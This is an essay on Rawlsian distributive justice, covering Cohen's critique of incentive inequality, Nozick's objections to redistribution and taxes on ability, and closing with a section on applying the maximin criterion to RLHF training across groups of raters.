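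Suppose the doctor, who earns £40,000, may count his own interests *M* times as much as other people's, and that an extra pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. With that weighting, a pound is worth more to him than to the people he could help as long as his income is less than *M* times theirs. If they have £15,000 each and *M* is 2, he may keep £30,000 and should give up the other £10,000. If *M* is 3, he may keep up to £45,000, and so his whole salary. The lax reading sets no such ratio, and would permit a salary of £400,000 if he refused to work for less and the worst-off still gained from paying him.

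A Rawlsian who relies on the prerogative has therefore replaced the lax difference principle with the strict one, limited by a right to favour oneself. Cohen thought this a possible view of justice, but it is not the view Rawls put forward.

Under the prerogative, a just person may sometimes ask for more than the strict reading allows. By conceding this, Cohen gave up any claim that a just society would have exactly equal incomes once burdens were taken into account. He thought the remaining inequality would be small, but its size depends on *M*, for which he gave no figure.

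### A brother's music lessons

Estlund (1998), in *Liberalism, Equality, and Fraternity in Cohen's Critique of Rawls*, argued that this concession leads to much larger ones. If people may hold out for more money for their own sake, he reasoned, they may surely also do so for someone they love, to meet a moral duty that outweighs the claims of the worst-off, or for a lesser moral aim.

His main example is Paul, who enjoys running a restaurant for $30,000 a year but dreams of becoming a doctor in a poor area. His brother Peter has long looked after the home they share, though he finds housework a burden and would like to be a musician. Paul wants no more money for himself, but he will not become a doctor for less than $100,000, because only that would let Peter pursue his ambition too. Paul thinks it would be unfair to follow his own dream while Peter went on doing the chores.

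Paul could do the job for much less, and his demand creates a large inequality. But he makes the demand out of fraternity, the value that Cohen accused Rawls of neglecting. To condemn Paul, Cohen would have to put strangers' claims ahead of a brother's. In a second version, Paul has a wife, Pauline, who wants to leave accounting to design children's clothes. Unless Paul gets the higher salary, either she stays in a job she finds less fulfilling so that he can serve the poor, or he gives up medicine. Estlund doubted that leaving them with this choice was compatible with Cohen's concern for justice within families.

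This answer does not depend on limiting the difference principle to institutions. Estlund accepted for the sake of argument that principles of justice cover market and family decisions, and he agreed with Cohen that a just society needs an ethos that condemns unlimited selfishness. But he denied that such an ethos would make incentive payments unnecessary.

Cohen's point about the prerogative applies here too. Estlund's examples support a strict principle with several exceptions, but they do not justify a doctor in wanting $100,000 simply because he can get it. Cohen could also say that Paul acts well but the resulting distribution is still unjust. Macleod's *The Domain of Distributive Justice* (2012) examines Cohen's dispute with Rawls by distinguishing personal choices, institutions and states of affairs, and a judgement about one need not apply to the others.

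Some of Estlund's other examples would matter less in a just society. Mary wants extra pay to send her children to college, and Carl wants it to keep his ageing mother in her own home. Fair equality of opportunity should solve Mary's problem, and public services could solve Carl's. Larry, who has an expensive artistic hobby, and Sara, who wants to visit a distant friend, would still have their reasons for wanting more pay.

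Even a few people with good reasons to ask for more could have a large effect on pay, because employers usually set a salary for a post without asking what the money is for. If a hospital can fill its last vacancy only by offering Paul $100,000, it will probably have to pay its other doctors the same, including those who would have come for $50,000. An ethos of justice would require many of them to give the difference back. Whether they returned the money would matter far more to the worst-off than whether Paul was right to ask for it.

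Estlund admitted that nobody can say how much inequality conscientious people would produce. He did not regard this as a gap in Rawls's theory, because reasonable citizens may disagree about how far someone may favour a brother over a stranger. But he concluded that the difference principle is less egalitarian than it is reputed to be, and he looked to Rawls's guarantee of equal political liberties for a firmer limit on inequality.

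### Equality or the free market

Narveson agrees with Cohen that Rawls's defence of incentives fails, but draws the opposite conclusion. He had raised the problem in the 1970s in a short dialogue, in which a well-off man offers to work harder, to everyone's benefit, if he gets the bigger share. When asked why he won't do it for an equal share, the man can only say that he is built that way, and he finally admits that he does not care very much about justice.

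Narveson concludes that Rawls must choose between strict equality and a free market. If justice starts from equality, a person's wish for more money cannot justify inequality, since the purpose of justice is to restrain such wishes. If liberty comes first, as Rawls held, Narveson thinks it should include the freedom to sell one's work on any terms that others accept. The able may then hold out for whatever they can get, and the difference principle has no role.

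Narveson prefers the market. He accepts that nobody earns their natural talents but denies that it is wrong to profit from them, and he calls it arbitrary to exclude economic freedoms from the basic liberties. Rawls excluded them because he did not think people needed unlimited freedom of contract to live as free and equal citizens. They do need some choice of occupation, and Cohen also opposed forcing the doctor to practise medicine.

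The choice between equality and the market is less stark than Narveson suggests. People can, like Paul, give real weight to the worst-off in their working lives without giving them all the weight. Narveson thinks no principle justifies stopping partway, because a mere preference cannot override justice. But Paul is not appealing to a mere preference, and someone who claims a limited right to favour herself is appealing to a moral principle, even if she can't state its exact limit.

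Narveson makes a stronger objection when he says that Cohen assumed the value of equality instead of arguing for it. Cohen acknowledged in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* that some readers would not share his egalitarian intuition. Cohen's criticism therefore has force only for people who already agree that the able have no special claim to the market value of their talents. A surgeon who believes that her labour is hers to sell at any price can say so to a hospital porter, and they can argue about whether she is right. If she accepts the difference principle, she has to give him some other reason for wanting more, such as the strain of her work or the needs of her family.

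## Whether equality requires coercion

Cohen hoped that able people would give up extra pay willingly. Many critics of redistribution doubt that they would, and conclude that equality requires coercion. They may mean that governments collect taxes by threatening people, that no pattern of distribution can last without constant interference, or that a society that equalises incomes will lose output unless it forces able people to work. People often confuse these charges, but they differ. For example, a government may imprison people for refusing to pay income tax while still leaving them free to choose their jobs.

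### Threats behind taxes and behind property

Governments use threats to enforce both taxes and property rights. If a homeless man sleeps in an empty office, the police remove him, and a court may punish him if he returns. A society with very low taxes still threatens people, though not always the same people that a society with higher taxes would threaten.

Robert Nozick, the best-known philosophical critic of redistribution, accepted whatever taxes a minimal state needs, as *Taxation, Forced Labor, and Theft* explains. Such a state does little more than protect people from violence, theft and fraud. He objected to taxes for welfare, the arts or scientific research. He could say that the police enforce the owner's rights when they clear the office, while a tax for welfare violates the rights of owners.

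That answer depends on a view about who owns what. If people fully own their pre-tax income, redistribution takes something that belongs to them, but if just property rules include a tax, someone who doesn't pay it is keeping what belongs to others. The state makes the same threat in both cases, so pointing to the threat doesn't show which view is right.

Rawls expected people in a just society to pay taxes mostly from conviction. In a 1958 essay, he wrote of a "duty of fair play" that forbids free riding on other people's taxes (discussed in Desmarais-Tremblay, 2026, *Incentives and taxation in Rawls's institutional theory of justice*). Some enforcement would still be useful, since even willing taxpayers want to know that their neighbours are paying.

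### Wilt Chamberlain's quarter of a million

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argued that freedom upsets any fixed pattern of shares:

1. Suppose that a society has whatever distribution you think just. Call it D1.
2. The basketball player Wilt Chamberlain signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket.
3. Over a season, a million people willingly pay to see him. He now has $250,000 more, and the society has a new distribution, D2.
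4. The fans were entitled to their money under D1, so they were entitled to give it to him. People who don't care about basketball have the same shares as before.
5. D2 is therefore just, even if it no longer fits the pattern that made D1 just.

To restore the pattern, a government must either stop the fans from paying or take the money back. In *Libertarianism*, a course reading that retells the story with Michael Jordan, the conclusion is that the government would have to intervene "repeatedly and continuously".

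Nozick's argument is a good one against strict equality of holdings, under which two neighbours could not exchange a guitar for a week's gardening without someone checking whether their shares were still equal. It is much weaker against the difference principle. Jones (2001), in *Rawls, Liberalism, and Leisure*, reports that the philosopher Will Kymlicka accused Nozick of assuming that the starting distribution, D1, gave people absolute rights over their shares. Nobody who believes in redistribution would have chosen a starting distribution that included such rights.

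Suppose instead that D1 includes a tax of 40 per cent on income above $50,000. If Chamberlain has no other income, he pays $80,000 and keeps $170,000. The fans still watch him, and no official has to approve their tickets. *Inequality, Freedom, and Power* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2005) makes the underlying point that a fan's right to spend 25 cents does not give Chamberlain a right to receive all of it.

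Rawls replies that the difference principle governs the basic structure, so a government can follow it by setting general rules in advance and leaving people to make their own bargains. In 1967 he suggested steep taxes on inheritances and gifts, with a flat-rate tax on spending to pay for public services. A government could collect these taxes without comparing Chamberlain's income with his fans'.

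Nozick could answer that an annual tax is still unending interference. That is true, but enforcing property is also unending, and people can plan around a tax they know about.

Nozick was also too quick to say that nobody else is affected. Cohen replied to the Chamberlain argument in a 1977 article. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's "Wilt Chamberlain" Argument for Libertarianism* (2024) gives its subtitle as "How Patterns Preserve Liberty". Cohen later argued for limiting holdings partly because they can bring "an unacceptable amount of power over others". One rich athlete may be harmless, but if many people make fortunes and leave them to their children, a few families may come to own the newspapers and finance the politicians, and people who never bought a ticket will have less say in how their country is run.

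*What Does Wilt Chamberlain Owe to Society?* (2026) defends Nozick against the objection that the distribution of talent is morally arbitrary, and concludes that there is still no rationale for redistribution. Even if the objection fails, the Chamberlain argument doesn't show this. It assumes that the initial distribution, D1, is just and concerns what may follow from it, so it cannot show that a just D1 would have no taxes.

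### Whether a tax on earnings is forced labour

Nozick argued more directly that "taxation of earnings from labor is on a par with forced labor." If a nurse works 40 hours a week and pays a quarter of her wages in tax, she works ten of those hours for other people's purposes. Nearly everyone would object if the government made her work ten unpaid hours in a soup kitchen, and Nozick saw no important difference between that and the tax.

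Nozick supported this by comparing a man who works extra hours to buy things with one who stops early because he prefers free time. In the passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…* (2024) reproduces, Nozick asks why the state may take some of the first man's goods to help the needy if it may not take some of the second man's leisure. Someone who likes films has to earn money for a ticket and pay tax on those earnings, while someone who likes sunsets can enjoy them without earning anything.

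The usual reply is that an income tax leaves people free to earn less. Unlike a forced labourer, the nurse can cut her hours, change jobs or retire early, and her tax falls when she does. Nozick anticipated this reply. *Nozick and Taxation as Forced Labor* (Noah, 2023) quotes his answer that the state threatens force to limit people's alternatives to "paying taxes or bare subsistence".

Most of a high earner's choices about work, however, fall between those alternatives. A surgeon can live comfortably as a general practitioner, a teacher or a part-time surgeon. Forced labour is terrible largely because someone else decides how a person spends her days, and an income tax leaves that decision with her. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *More on Talents* accepts at least that when Rawls's followers treat talents as a common asset, they mean that the state may tax people's income, not force them at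 gunpoint to use their talents.

But this reply does not explain why the man who likes films should pay tax and the man who likes sunsets should not. If both could earn the same amount, they have the same opportunities. Nozick would treat them alike by taxing neither to help the needy. Another way is to tax both on what they could earn.

### Musgrave's objection and a tax on ability

In 1974, Richard Musgrave objected that Rawls's index of primary goods left out leisure. He also argued that an income tax designed to help the worst-off favours able people who like free time, because they earn little and so contribute little. A tax on earning capacity would remove that advantage.

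Rawls (1974), in *Reply to Alexander and Musgrave*, denied that this made maximin merely second best, and allowed that leisure might count as a primary good. Counting leisure helps to decide who may receive support, as with the Malibu surfer, but it helps less in deciding who should pay. An able person who works ten hours a week would then count as well off, but her main advantage is her leisure, which an income tax can't reach.

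Zelenak (2006), in *Taxing Endowment*, traces the idea of taxing ability to Francis Walker, the first president of the American Economic Association, who in 1888 called it the "only theoretically just form of taxation". A century later, the economist David Bradford compared a professional quarterback who plays one afternoon a week with an unskilled man who works very long hours. Bradford thought the quarterback should ideally pay more tax even if he earned less, because he had better opportunities.

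A fixed tax based on ability would remove the incentive problem. Suppose a man can earn $100 an hour and values an hour of free time at $80. If a 30 per cent income tax leaves him $70, he takes the hour off, and $20 of value is lost. If he owes a fixed sum that doesn't depend on his earnings, he keeps the whole $100, so he works. Governments tax earnings mainly because they cannot observe ability.

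A fixed tax can be much worse for someone who dislikes her best-paid job. Suppose a woman could earn 200 as a surgeon but prefers to write novels for 20.

| | As a surgeon | As a writer | Gain from choosing surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| Income tax of 40% | 120 | 12 | 108 |
| Fixed tax of 80 | 120 | −60 | 180 |

Suppose a woman can earn 200 as a surgeon or 20 as a writer. As a surgeon, she pays 80 under either an income tax or a fixed tax. The income tax makes surgery less rewarding, so she may decide to write instead, and the government then collects 8. The fixed tax causes no loss of output because she still gains the full 180 by choosing surgery. But as a writer she would owe 60 more than she has, so she can pay the tax only by working as a surgeon, even though the law never mentions surgery.

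In 1981, Ronald Dworkin named this problem the "slavery of the talented". In his theory of equality, people start with equal purchasing power and bid for the world's resources in an auction. He considered auctioning their labour too. To keep her own time, a surgeon would then have to outbid everyone who wanted an operation, while a person without rare skills could buy his free time cheaply. Dworkin therefore left labour out of the auction. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) argues that he rejected the idea too quickly, because how the talented would fare depends on details of the auction that he had not specified.

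In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls rejected a tax on ability because it would force the more able into highly paid occupations and interfere with "their liberty to conduct their life". This objection is moral, so it would still apply if governments could measure ability perfectly. Rawls could deny that maximin with an income tax was merely second best because he thought the supposedly better tax was unjust.

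Mirrlees showed that a utilitarian government able to observe ability would give everyone the same consumption and have the most able work the longest, which would make them the worst off. A government following the maximin criterion would stop before making them the worst off if it counted lost leisure as a loss. If it counted only income, it could keep raising the fixed tax on able people until they had no more than anyone else and hardly any free time.

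### How much of a person's time

The legal scholar Kirk Stark thinks Rawls and Dworkin cannot object to a tax on ability without also accepting Nozick's objection to income tax. He compares a sculptor and a lawyer, who could each earn $500,000 a year in corporate law. A 20 per cent tax on ability makes the sculptor practise law for a fifth of the year, while a 20 per cent income tax makes the lawyer settle for a $400,000 painting instead of the $500,000 one she wants. Stark sees no difference in liberty between the two cases, because each person loses a fifth of what they care about.

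His example assumes that the sculptor can practise law part-time at the full hourly rate. Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel, who devised an earlier version of the case, assumed that the sculptor could not, and would have almost no time left for sculpture. Zelenak thinks their assumption fits most professions better. A film star could pay the tax by making one film a year, but few law firms or hospitals offer anything similar.

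If the surgeon could operate for two-fifths of the year, she would earn the 80 she owed and could write for the rest. That would be a serious burden but not slavery, so Stark is right that a low tax on ability need not enslave anyone. It still differs in an important way from an income tax, which a person can reduce by choosing other work, because she owes a tax on ability whatever job she takes.

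The economist Louis Kaplow suggested capping a tax on ability at 90 per cent of what a person actually earns. The writer would then pay 18 of her 20 and keep 2. She would not have to operate, though she would probably need another job to support herself. The government would get 18 instead of 80, so protecting her freedom this way would mean giving up most of the revenue that made the tax attractive.

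Daniel Markovits treated the question as a choice of insurance. He imagined people who know which wages their society pays but not what their own skills will earn. They could agree to bring everyone up to the average wage, but nobody would take that risk, because everybody with above-average earning power would have to work full-time at their best-paid job and hand over everything they earned above the average. Using American wages from 1999, Markovits estimated that people would insure themselves only up to a level more than 25 per cent below the average. Even people who might turn out to be poor would therefore have reason to limit what the poor can claim.

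### The doctor who would rather garden

Cohen opposed forced labour too, so he faced an apparent trilemma. A society seems able to have only two of three things: equality, free choice of occupation, and Pareto efficiency, which means that no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

Holbo (2009), in *Lewd and Prude, the Scalpel or the Hoe*, describes Cohen's example of a woman who could be a gardener or a doctor and would do far more good as a doctor. She would rather garden than practise medicine if both paid £20,000, but she would become a doctor for £50,000. Everyone else in the example has £20,000, and her patients would gladly pay the extra £30,000 for her care.

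| Arrangement | Equal pay | Efficient | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gardens for £20,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
| She accepts £50,000 to be a doctor | No | Yes | Yes |
| The state makes her a doctor for £20,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| She chooses to be a doctor for £20,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

It is inefficient for a doctor not to practise if paying her £50,000 to do so would make both her and her patients better off. Rawls's theory permits this payment if the worst-off also gain.

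Cohen answered the trilemma with the fourth arrangement, in which a doctor who shares an ethos of justice takes the job without extra pay and without being forced. Thrasher and Hankins (2013) explain that, on his view, the three values conflict only because people are not egalitarian enough. Cohen asked this only of someone who would have a good life as a doctor, though a slightly better one as a gardener. He also thought that she could not refuse on grounds of self-fulfilment if she would give up gardening for £30,000.

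Cohen's explanation of why the state may tax the gardener but not conscript her is less convincing. According to Otsuka's article *Freedom of occupational choice*, Cohen objected to the intrusive questions officials would have to ask about people's feelings towards different jobs. Holbo adds practical worries, such as resentful doctors and students who avoid biology for fear of being drafted. But if the gardener had published a diary that set out her feelings exactly, officials would not need to pry, and ordering her to work in a hospital would still be much worse than taxing her. Fabre (2010), in *Distributive Justice and Freedom*, argues that Cohen's arguments against coerced labour fail, especially since he supports coercive taxation. A better explanation is that conscription settles how she will spend most of her waking life, the same consideration that separates an income tax from a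 fixed tax.

It is also unclear how the gardener would know that she is needed as a doctor. In a war, the wounded people in the street would make it obvious. In peacetime, Holbo argues, a shortage of doctors may mean only that the government has capped their pay too low. One gardener who heroically becomes a doctor will not end the shortage, but higher pay might. In the discussion below the essay, the political theorist Jacob Levy adds that people learn from wages where their skills are most valuable.

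Cohen borrowed an answer from the political theorist Joseph Carens, who proposed leaving wages unequal before tax and equalising them afterwards. The hospital would offer £50,000 and the government would take £30,000 of it, so the woman would learn that patients needed her without becoming richer than they were. Holbo doubts that people would pursue higher wages they could not keep. The philosopher Chris Bertram replied that Cohen only had to show that people could do so, not that they would. That possibility is enough to prove that equality, efficiency and freedom are compatible, but it would be unwise to rely on it to staff a health service.

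### Pressure without force

Cohen denied that an ethos of justice, which no law enforces, restricts freedom. He argued that a person's own moral beliefs do not make her unfree. Someone who thinks she ought to help an old woman across the road does not lose her freedom when she sees one waiting at the kerb. Likewise, a gardener who believes she should become a doctor acts freely when she applies to medical school.

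The appeal to an egalitarian ethos is a good answer for people who share that ethos, but some people in a society would not. Suppose a gardener who could work as a doctor thinks she owes patients nothing. Her neighbours stop speaking to her, customers avoid her, and no landlord will rent her a house. She may end up with as little real choice as if she owed a fixed tax. *Unfree and Equal*, a master's thesis, challenges Cohen's claim that a just society can combine equality with free choice of occupation.

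John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* suggests where to draw the line between persuasion and coercion. He allowed people to reason and plead with someone who is living badly, but not to compel her, and he thought public opinion could be as oppressive as law. Neighbours may therefore tell the gardener that she is being selfish, but they may not organise to deprive her of a home. An ethos that respects this limit leaves her free, but some people will refuse to take part. When they do, society will lose either some equality or some output.

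Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Community and Diversity in Cohen's Socialist Utopia* raises a related worry about Cohen's later view that large differences in wealth damage community. People also grow apart because they differ in religion, taste and ambition. A community that could not tolerate small differences in income would have no obvious reason to tolerate these, and might come to resemble the colonies of the Hutterites, Christians who share their goods, eat together and shut out the internet. Cohen could reply that the ethos rests on justice and not on a wish for similar lives, but the comparison is still a fair warning about how close-knit groups make their members conform.

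In the Gifford Lectures, Cohen conceded that laws alone could not produce equality if capitalism had made people irreversibly selfish. His solution to the trilemma therefore depends on a change in people's motives that no government can order. *Incentive Inequalities and Freedom of Occupational Choice* (Mackay, 2015) instead argues that citizens of a Rawlsian society can justify incentive payments to one another by appealing to freedom of occupation. The doctor could tell a hospital porter that she must be paid more if everyone is to choose their own work. This justifies a government in offering £50,000, but it doesn't fully justify the doctor in insisting on it, since she would be just as free if she accepted £20,000.

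### What the priority of liberty rules out, and what it costs

The priority of the basic liberties rules out conscripting doctors in ordinary times, and it rules out a tax on ability that leaves a person only one job she can afford to do. It allows taxes on income, spending and inheritance.

According to Essential Scholars' *Essential Nozick* (2023), Nozick argued that Rawls was inconsistent in giving everyone equal rights and then violating them by taxing some people to help others. The objection works only if those rights include a right to all of one's earnings, which Rawls did not count among the basic liberties. Econlib's *Rights, Restrictions, and Reality* reports that Nozick, like Narveson, saw no coherent reason to protect speech and religion more strongly than commerce.

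Occupational choice suggests a reason to distinguish taxation from forced labour. A surgeon's work fills most of her day and shapes her abilities, friendships and ambitions. A 40 per cent tax reduces what she can buy but still lets her decide what kind of life to lead. A very high tax can make some kinds of life unaffordable, so the distinction is not perfectly sharp, but that is no reason to treat every tax as forced labour.

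The worst-off lose out when a doctor is free to write novels instead of practising medicine. The government collects 8 in tax instead of 80, and her patients lose her skills. Jones illustrates the problem with two farmers, one of whom cannot produce food. If the able farmer grows more than he needs, a liberal state may take some of it to save his neighbour. If he grows only enough for himself and spends the afternoon resting, the state may not make him work, although his neighbour's need is the same. Jones concludes that liberalism favours people who choose leisure over wealth.

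One idle farmer matters little in a large society, because thousands of others grow a surplus, but in a society of two his freedom not to work could be fatal to his neighbour. Rawls left room for such cases when he suggested that meeting basic needs might come before even the equal liberties. Jones rejects that suggestion because it would permit the state to violate freedom of the person to help others. It probably would, but few people think that a doctor may keep gardening while wounded people die outside her house.

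Arrow pointed out that above that level of need, the priority of liberty relies on Rawls's factual assumption that people will not give up liberty for more money once they reach a certain level of wealth. But a hospital porter who has never had a choice between two good careers might gladly limit a surgeon's freedom in exchange for a higher income. Rawls can answer that a state with the power to assign surgeons to hospitals could also assign porters to them, and that people with little money have fewer ways to escape a bad assignment.

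How much the worst-off lose if the government refuses to tax ability depends on how much more such a tax could raise. In the earlier model with an elasticity of 0.5, the best income tax gave the worst-off 38.5 units but reduced average earnings from 100 to 57.7. If a tax on ability left average earnings at 100, the government could tax people half of what they would earn and give everyone a grant of 50. Someone who earned twice the average would then have 150 instead of 77. In theory, refusing to tax ability therefore costs the worst-off at least 11.5 units.

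Most of that loss arises because the government cannot observe ability, not because it respects liberty. It could not collect the tax even if it were willing to force people to work. It can identify people who have already shown what they can do, such as a qualified surgeon who leaves medicine to write. But if it forced such surgeons to continue operating, students who wanted to keep their options open would have a reason not to train as surgeons, and the worst-off could end up with fewer doctors.

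## Maximin as a training objective for AI systems

Developers who train an AI model on the judgements of people who disagree must choose whether to serve those people well on average or to do the best they can for the people served worst. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns people's judgements into scores and trains the model to score well. In 2024, a group of computer scientists proposed training the model for whichever group it currently serves worst, which applies the maximin criterion to groups of raters.

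### From comparisons to a trained model

For a language model, a program that generates text, RLHF has three steps:

1. Developers train the model on examples of good answers. The result is the starting model.
2. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score.
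3. Developers train the language model to write answers that score highly. They subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from the starting model, because a model that chases scores alone may end up writing strange text that happens to score well.

Reward models usually rely on a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If two answers have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

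1/(1 + *e*^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to all of them would not change the predicted choices.

### One score for people who disagree

Suppose that 80 per cent of the comparisons come from raters who like brief answers and 20 per cent from raters who like detailed ones. When offered one of each, the first group picks the brief answer 90 per cent of the time and the second group picks it 10 per cent of the time. A single reward model learns the pooled figure, which is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 per cent. That is 16 points from the majority's figure and 64 points from the minority's. The language model then learns to write brief answers for everyone.

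The developer may favor the majority without ever having decided to, because each group's preferences are weighted by the number of comparisons it supplied. Whoever recruits the raters therefore determines whose preferences count. If most users want detailed answers but most raters do not, training will favor less detailed answers.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, gave this a general form. If a group supplies a share *η* of the comparisons, the distance between the pooled reward model and the one that fits the group is at least

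*ε*(1 − *η*)/4*D*

where *ε* measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and *D* is a limit on the size of the numbers that describe an answer. They derived a similar bound on how far the trained language model falls short of the best model for that group. Both bounds rise as the group's preferences become more unusual and as its share shrinks.

This impossibility result is a weaker argument for maximin than its name suggests, because it compares the trained model with one made for a single group. Any model serving two groups with conflicting wishes, including one trained by maximin, will fall short of that standard for at least one of them. The useful part of the result is that pooling puts most of the shortfall on small and unusual groups.

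Pooling comparisons, as standard RLHF does, does not maximise average welfare, Harsanyi's criterion, either. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe a population in which 70 per cent mildly favour an option and 30 per cent strongly oppose it. If each supporter gains 1 unit and each opponent loses 10, the average person loses 2.3 units. But supporters choose the option 73 per cent of the time and opponents almost never do, so it wins about 51 per cent of all comparisons and gets the higher score. It would still win if each opponent lost 1,000 units, because each comparison counts once however much the rater cares.

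Aouad and colleagues propose a different way of fitting the reward model, which ranks answers by average welfare if preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. With simulated raters, it cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. Preferences in their own example are lopsided, however, and there the new method would still favour the option most people prefer.

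### Training for the lowest group

Chakraborty and colleagues took their alternative from the economist Amartya Sen's discussion of an egalitarian rule, not directly from Rawls. They give each group *u* its own reward model *r*ᵤ and look for the language model *π* that achieves

max over *π* of min over *u* of { E[*r*ᵤ] − *β* × drift(*π*) }

Here E[*r*ᵤ] is the average score that the group's reward model gives *π*'s answers, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from the starting model.

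Developers often don't know which raters belong together, so the method first groups them. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The developer has to choose the number of groups in advance. Then, in each round of training, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected score and adjusts the language model to raise that score.

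The table extends the example of brief and detailed answers. A developer can keep the starting model or choose one of three others, each with a drift penalty of 1.

| Model | Majority's score (80%) | Minority's score (20%) | Average after penalty | Lowest after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Brief answers | 10 | 2 | 7.4 | 1 |
| Brief answer, then detail | 7 | 7 | 6.0 | 6 |
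| Detailed answers | 1 | 9 | 1.6 | 0 |

The average selects the model that writes brief answers, even though that model leaves the minority worse off than no further training would. Maximin selects the model that adds detail after a brief answer, whatever the sizes of the groups. The average would also select that model if the minority supplied more than 37.5 per cent of the comparisons.

The selected model gives both groups 7, but maximin does not require equality. Developers would still select this model under maximin if the minority's score were 9. Many fairness rules in machine learning do require equal results, such as equal error rates for different groups, and developers can satisfy them by making things worse for someone. Suppose a lender's software misjudges 10 per cent of one group's applications and 20 per cent of another's. Software that misjudges 22 per cent of both would satisfy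 a rule of equal error rates, but maximin would rule it out because the worse-off group's error rate would rise. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) identifies cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

### What the experiments found

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. Four-fifths of the comparisons favoured positive reviews and one-fifth favoured short ones. GPT-2 wrote positive but long reviews when trained with a single reward model, and positive, short ones when trained with the maximin objective. This was an easy case because a review can be both positive and short, so satisfying the two preferences required little compromise.

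They then used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with three pairs of groups that had different preferences. GPT-4 supplied the ratings by following a description of each group's tastes, and it also judged the results. The table shows how often GPT-4 rated the trained model's answers above those of the original Tulu2-7B.

| Pair and group | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
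| 1, majority | 56.0% | 55.1% | 57.5% |
| 1, minority | 52.0% | 45.1% | 60.0% |
| 2, majority | 53.7% | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| 2, minority | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| 3, majority | 55.9% | 56.0% | 57.8% |
| 3, minority | 52.6% | 45.0% | 55.6% |

When the minority supplied one comparison in eleven, training on a single reward gave the minority a win rate below 50 per cent in every pair, so the original model served it better. The problem began in the reward model, which in the first pair predicted the minority's choices correctly only 42 per cent of the time, worse than chance.

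The gains from maximin are less impressive than they look. Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have trained the maximin reward models on equal groups, so the fair comparison is with the first column of figures. Compared with that column, maximin raises the lower win rate in each pair by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points. The test used only 50 questions, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 7 points. Maximin also did slightly better for the majority in every pair. Giving priority to the worst-off should usually leave someone else worse off, so either these groups' wishes hardly conflicted or chance produced part of the gain.

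The method has nonetheless been influential among researchers. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz published a successor the following year and describe the original as the de facto framework for treating groups of raters fairly. Neither team reports a deployed system trained this way, so it is unclear whether any company uses the method in a product.

### When the minority is small

The maximin objective protects a small group as much as a large one, but only if the developer knows what the group wants. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, and the bound on its error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. A model trained on a hundredth of the data therefore has an error bound about ten times as large as one trained on all of it.

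In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) proposed learning shared traits from everyone's comparisons, and using each group's own data only to learn how much weight that group gives each trait. They compared the two methods on film reviews and school mathematics problems. For the reviews, the majority wanted short ones, while the minority wanted positive ones and, to a lesser degree, short ones. For the mathematics problems, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred brief answers and the minority preferred step-by-step ones. The table shows the minority's average score.

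| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A maximin model with perfect knowledge of both groups' preferences scored 0.808 on the reviews and 0.415 on the maths. On the reviews, the original method served the minority steadily worse as the minority's share of the data fell, and the new method did better throughout. On the maths, the original method did worst when the minority supplied 5 per cent of the data, not 1 per cent, and it beat the new method once that share reached 15 per cent. In both tasks, the two groups had something in common, which is the situation the new method was designed for. A minority that shares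 little with the majority would gain less from the majority's data.

### Scores are not primary goods

To apply maximin, a developer has to know whether one group's score is lower than another's, and comparisons between answers cannot establish that. Suppose the developer adds 6 to each of the minority's scores in the example of the four models. The formula still predicts the same choices by raters. The average still selects brief answers, since every model's average rises by 1.2. But the lowest score after the penalty is now 7 for the brief model and 6 for the one that adds detail, so maximin selects a different model even though no rater's preferences have changed.

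Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) face the same problem in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, a theoretical study of several ways to combine groups' rewards. They use the family of formulas behind Arrow's result about risk aversion. The simple average is at one end, maximin is the limit at the other, and Nash's objective, the product of the rewards, is between them. They fix the constant in everyone's rewards beforehand and note that a different constant may change which model is chosen.

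One remedy is to measure each group's gain over the starting model. This removes the arbitrary constant but changes the moral question. A group the starting model serves badly and one it serves well would both begin at zero, whereas Rawls compares how well off people are, not how much they have gained.

Even then, the size of a gain depends on how consistently people choose. Raters who always pick the same kind of answer appear to have strong preferences, while careless or undecided raters appear to have weak ones. Mukherjee and colleagues claim to prove that the worst-off group is the one whose scores favor particular answers least. This cannot hold for every choice of constants, because adding a constant to one group's scores can change which group scores lowest without changing which answers any group prefers. Where the claim does hold, maximin may protect the group that cares least.

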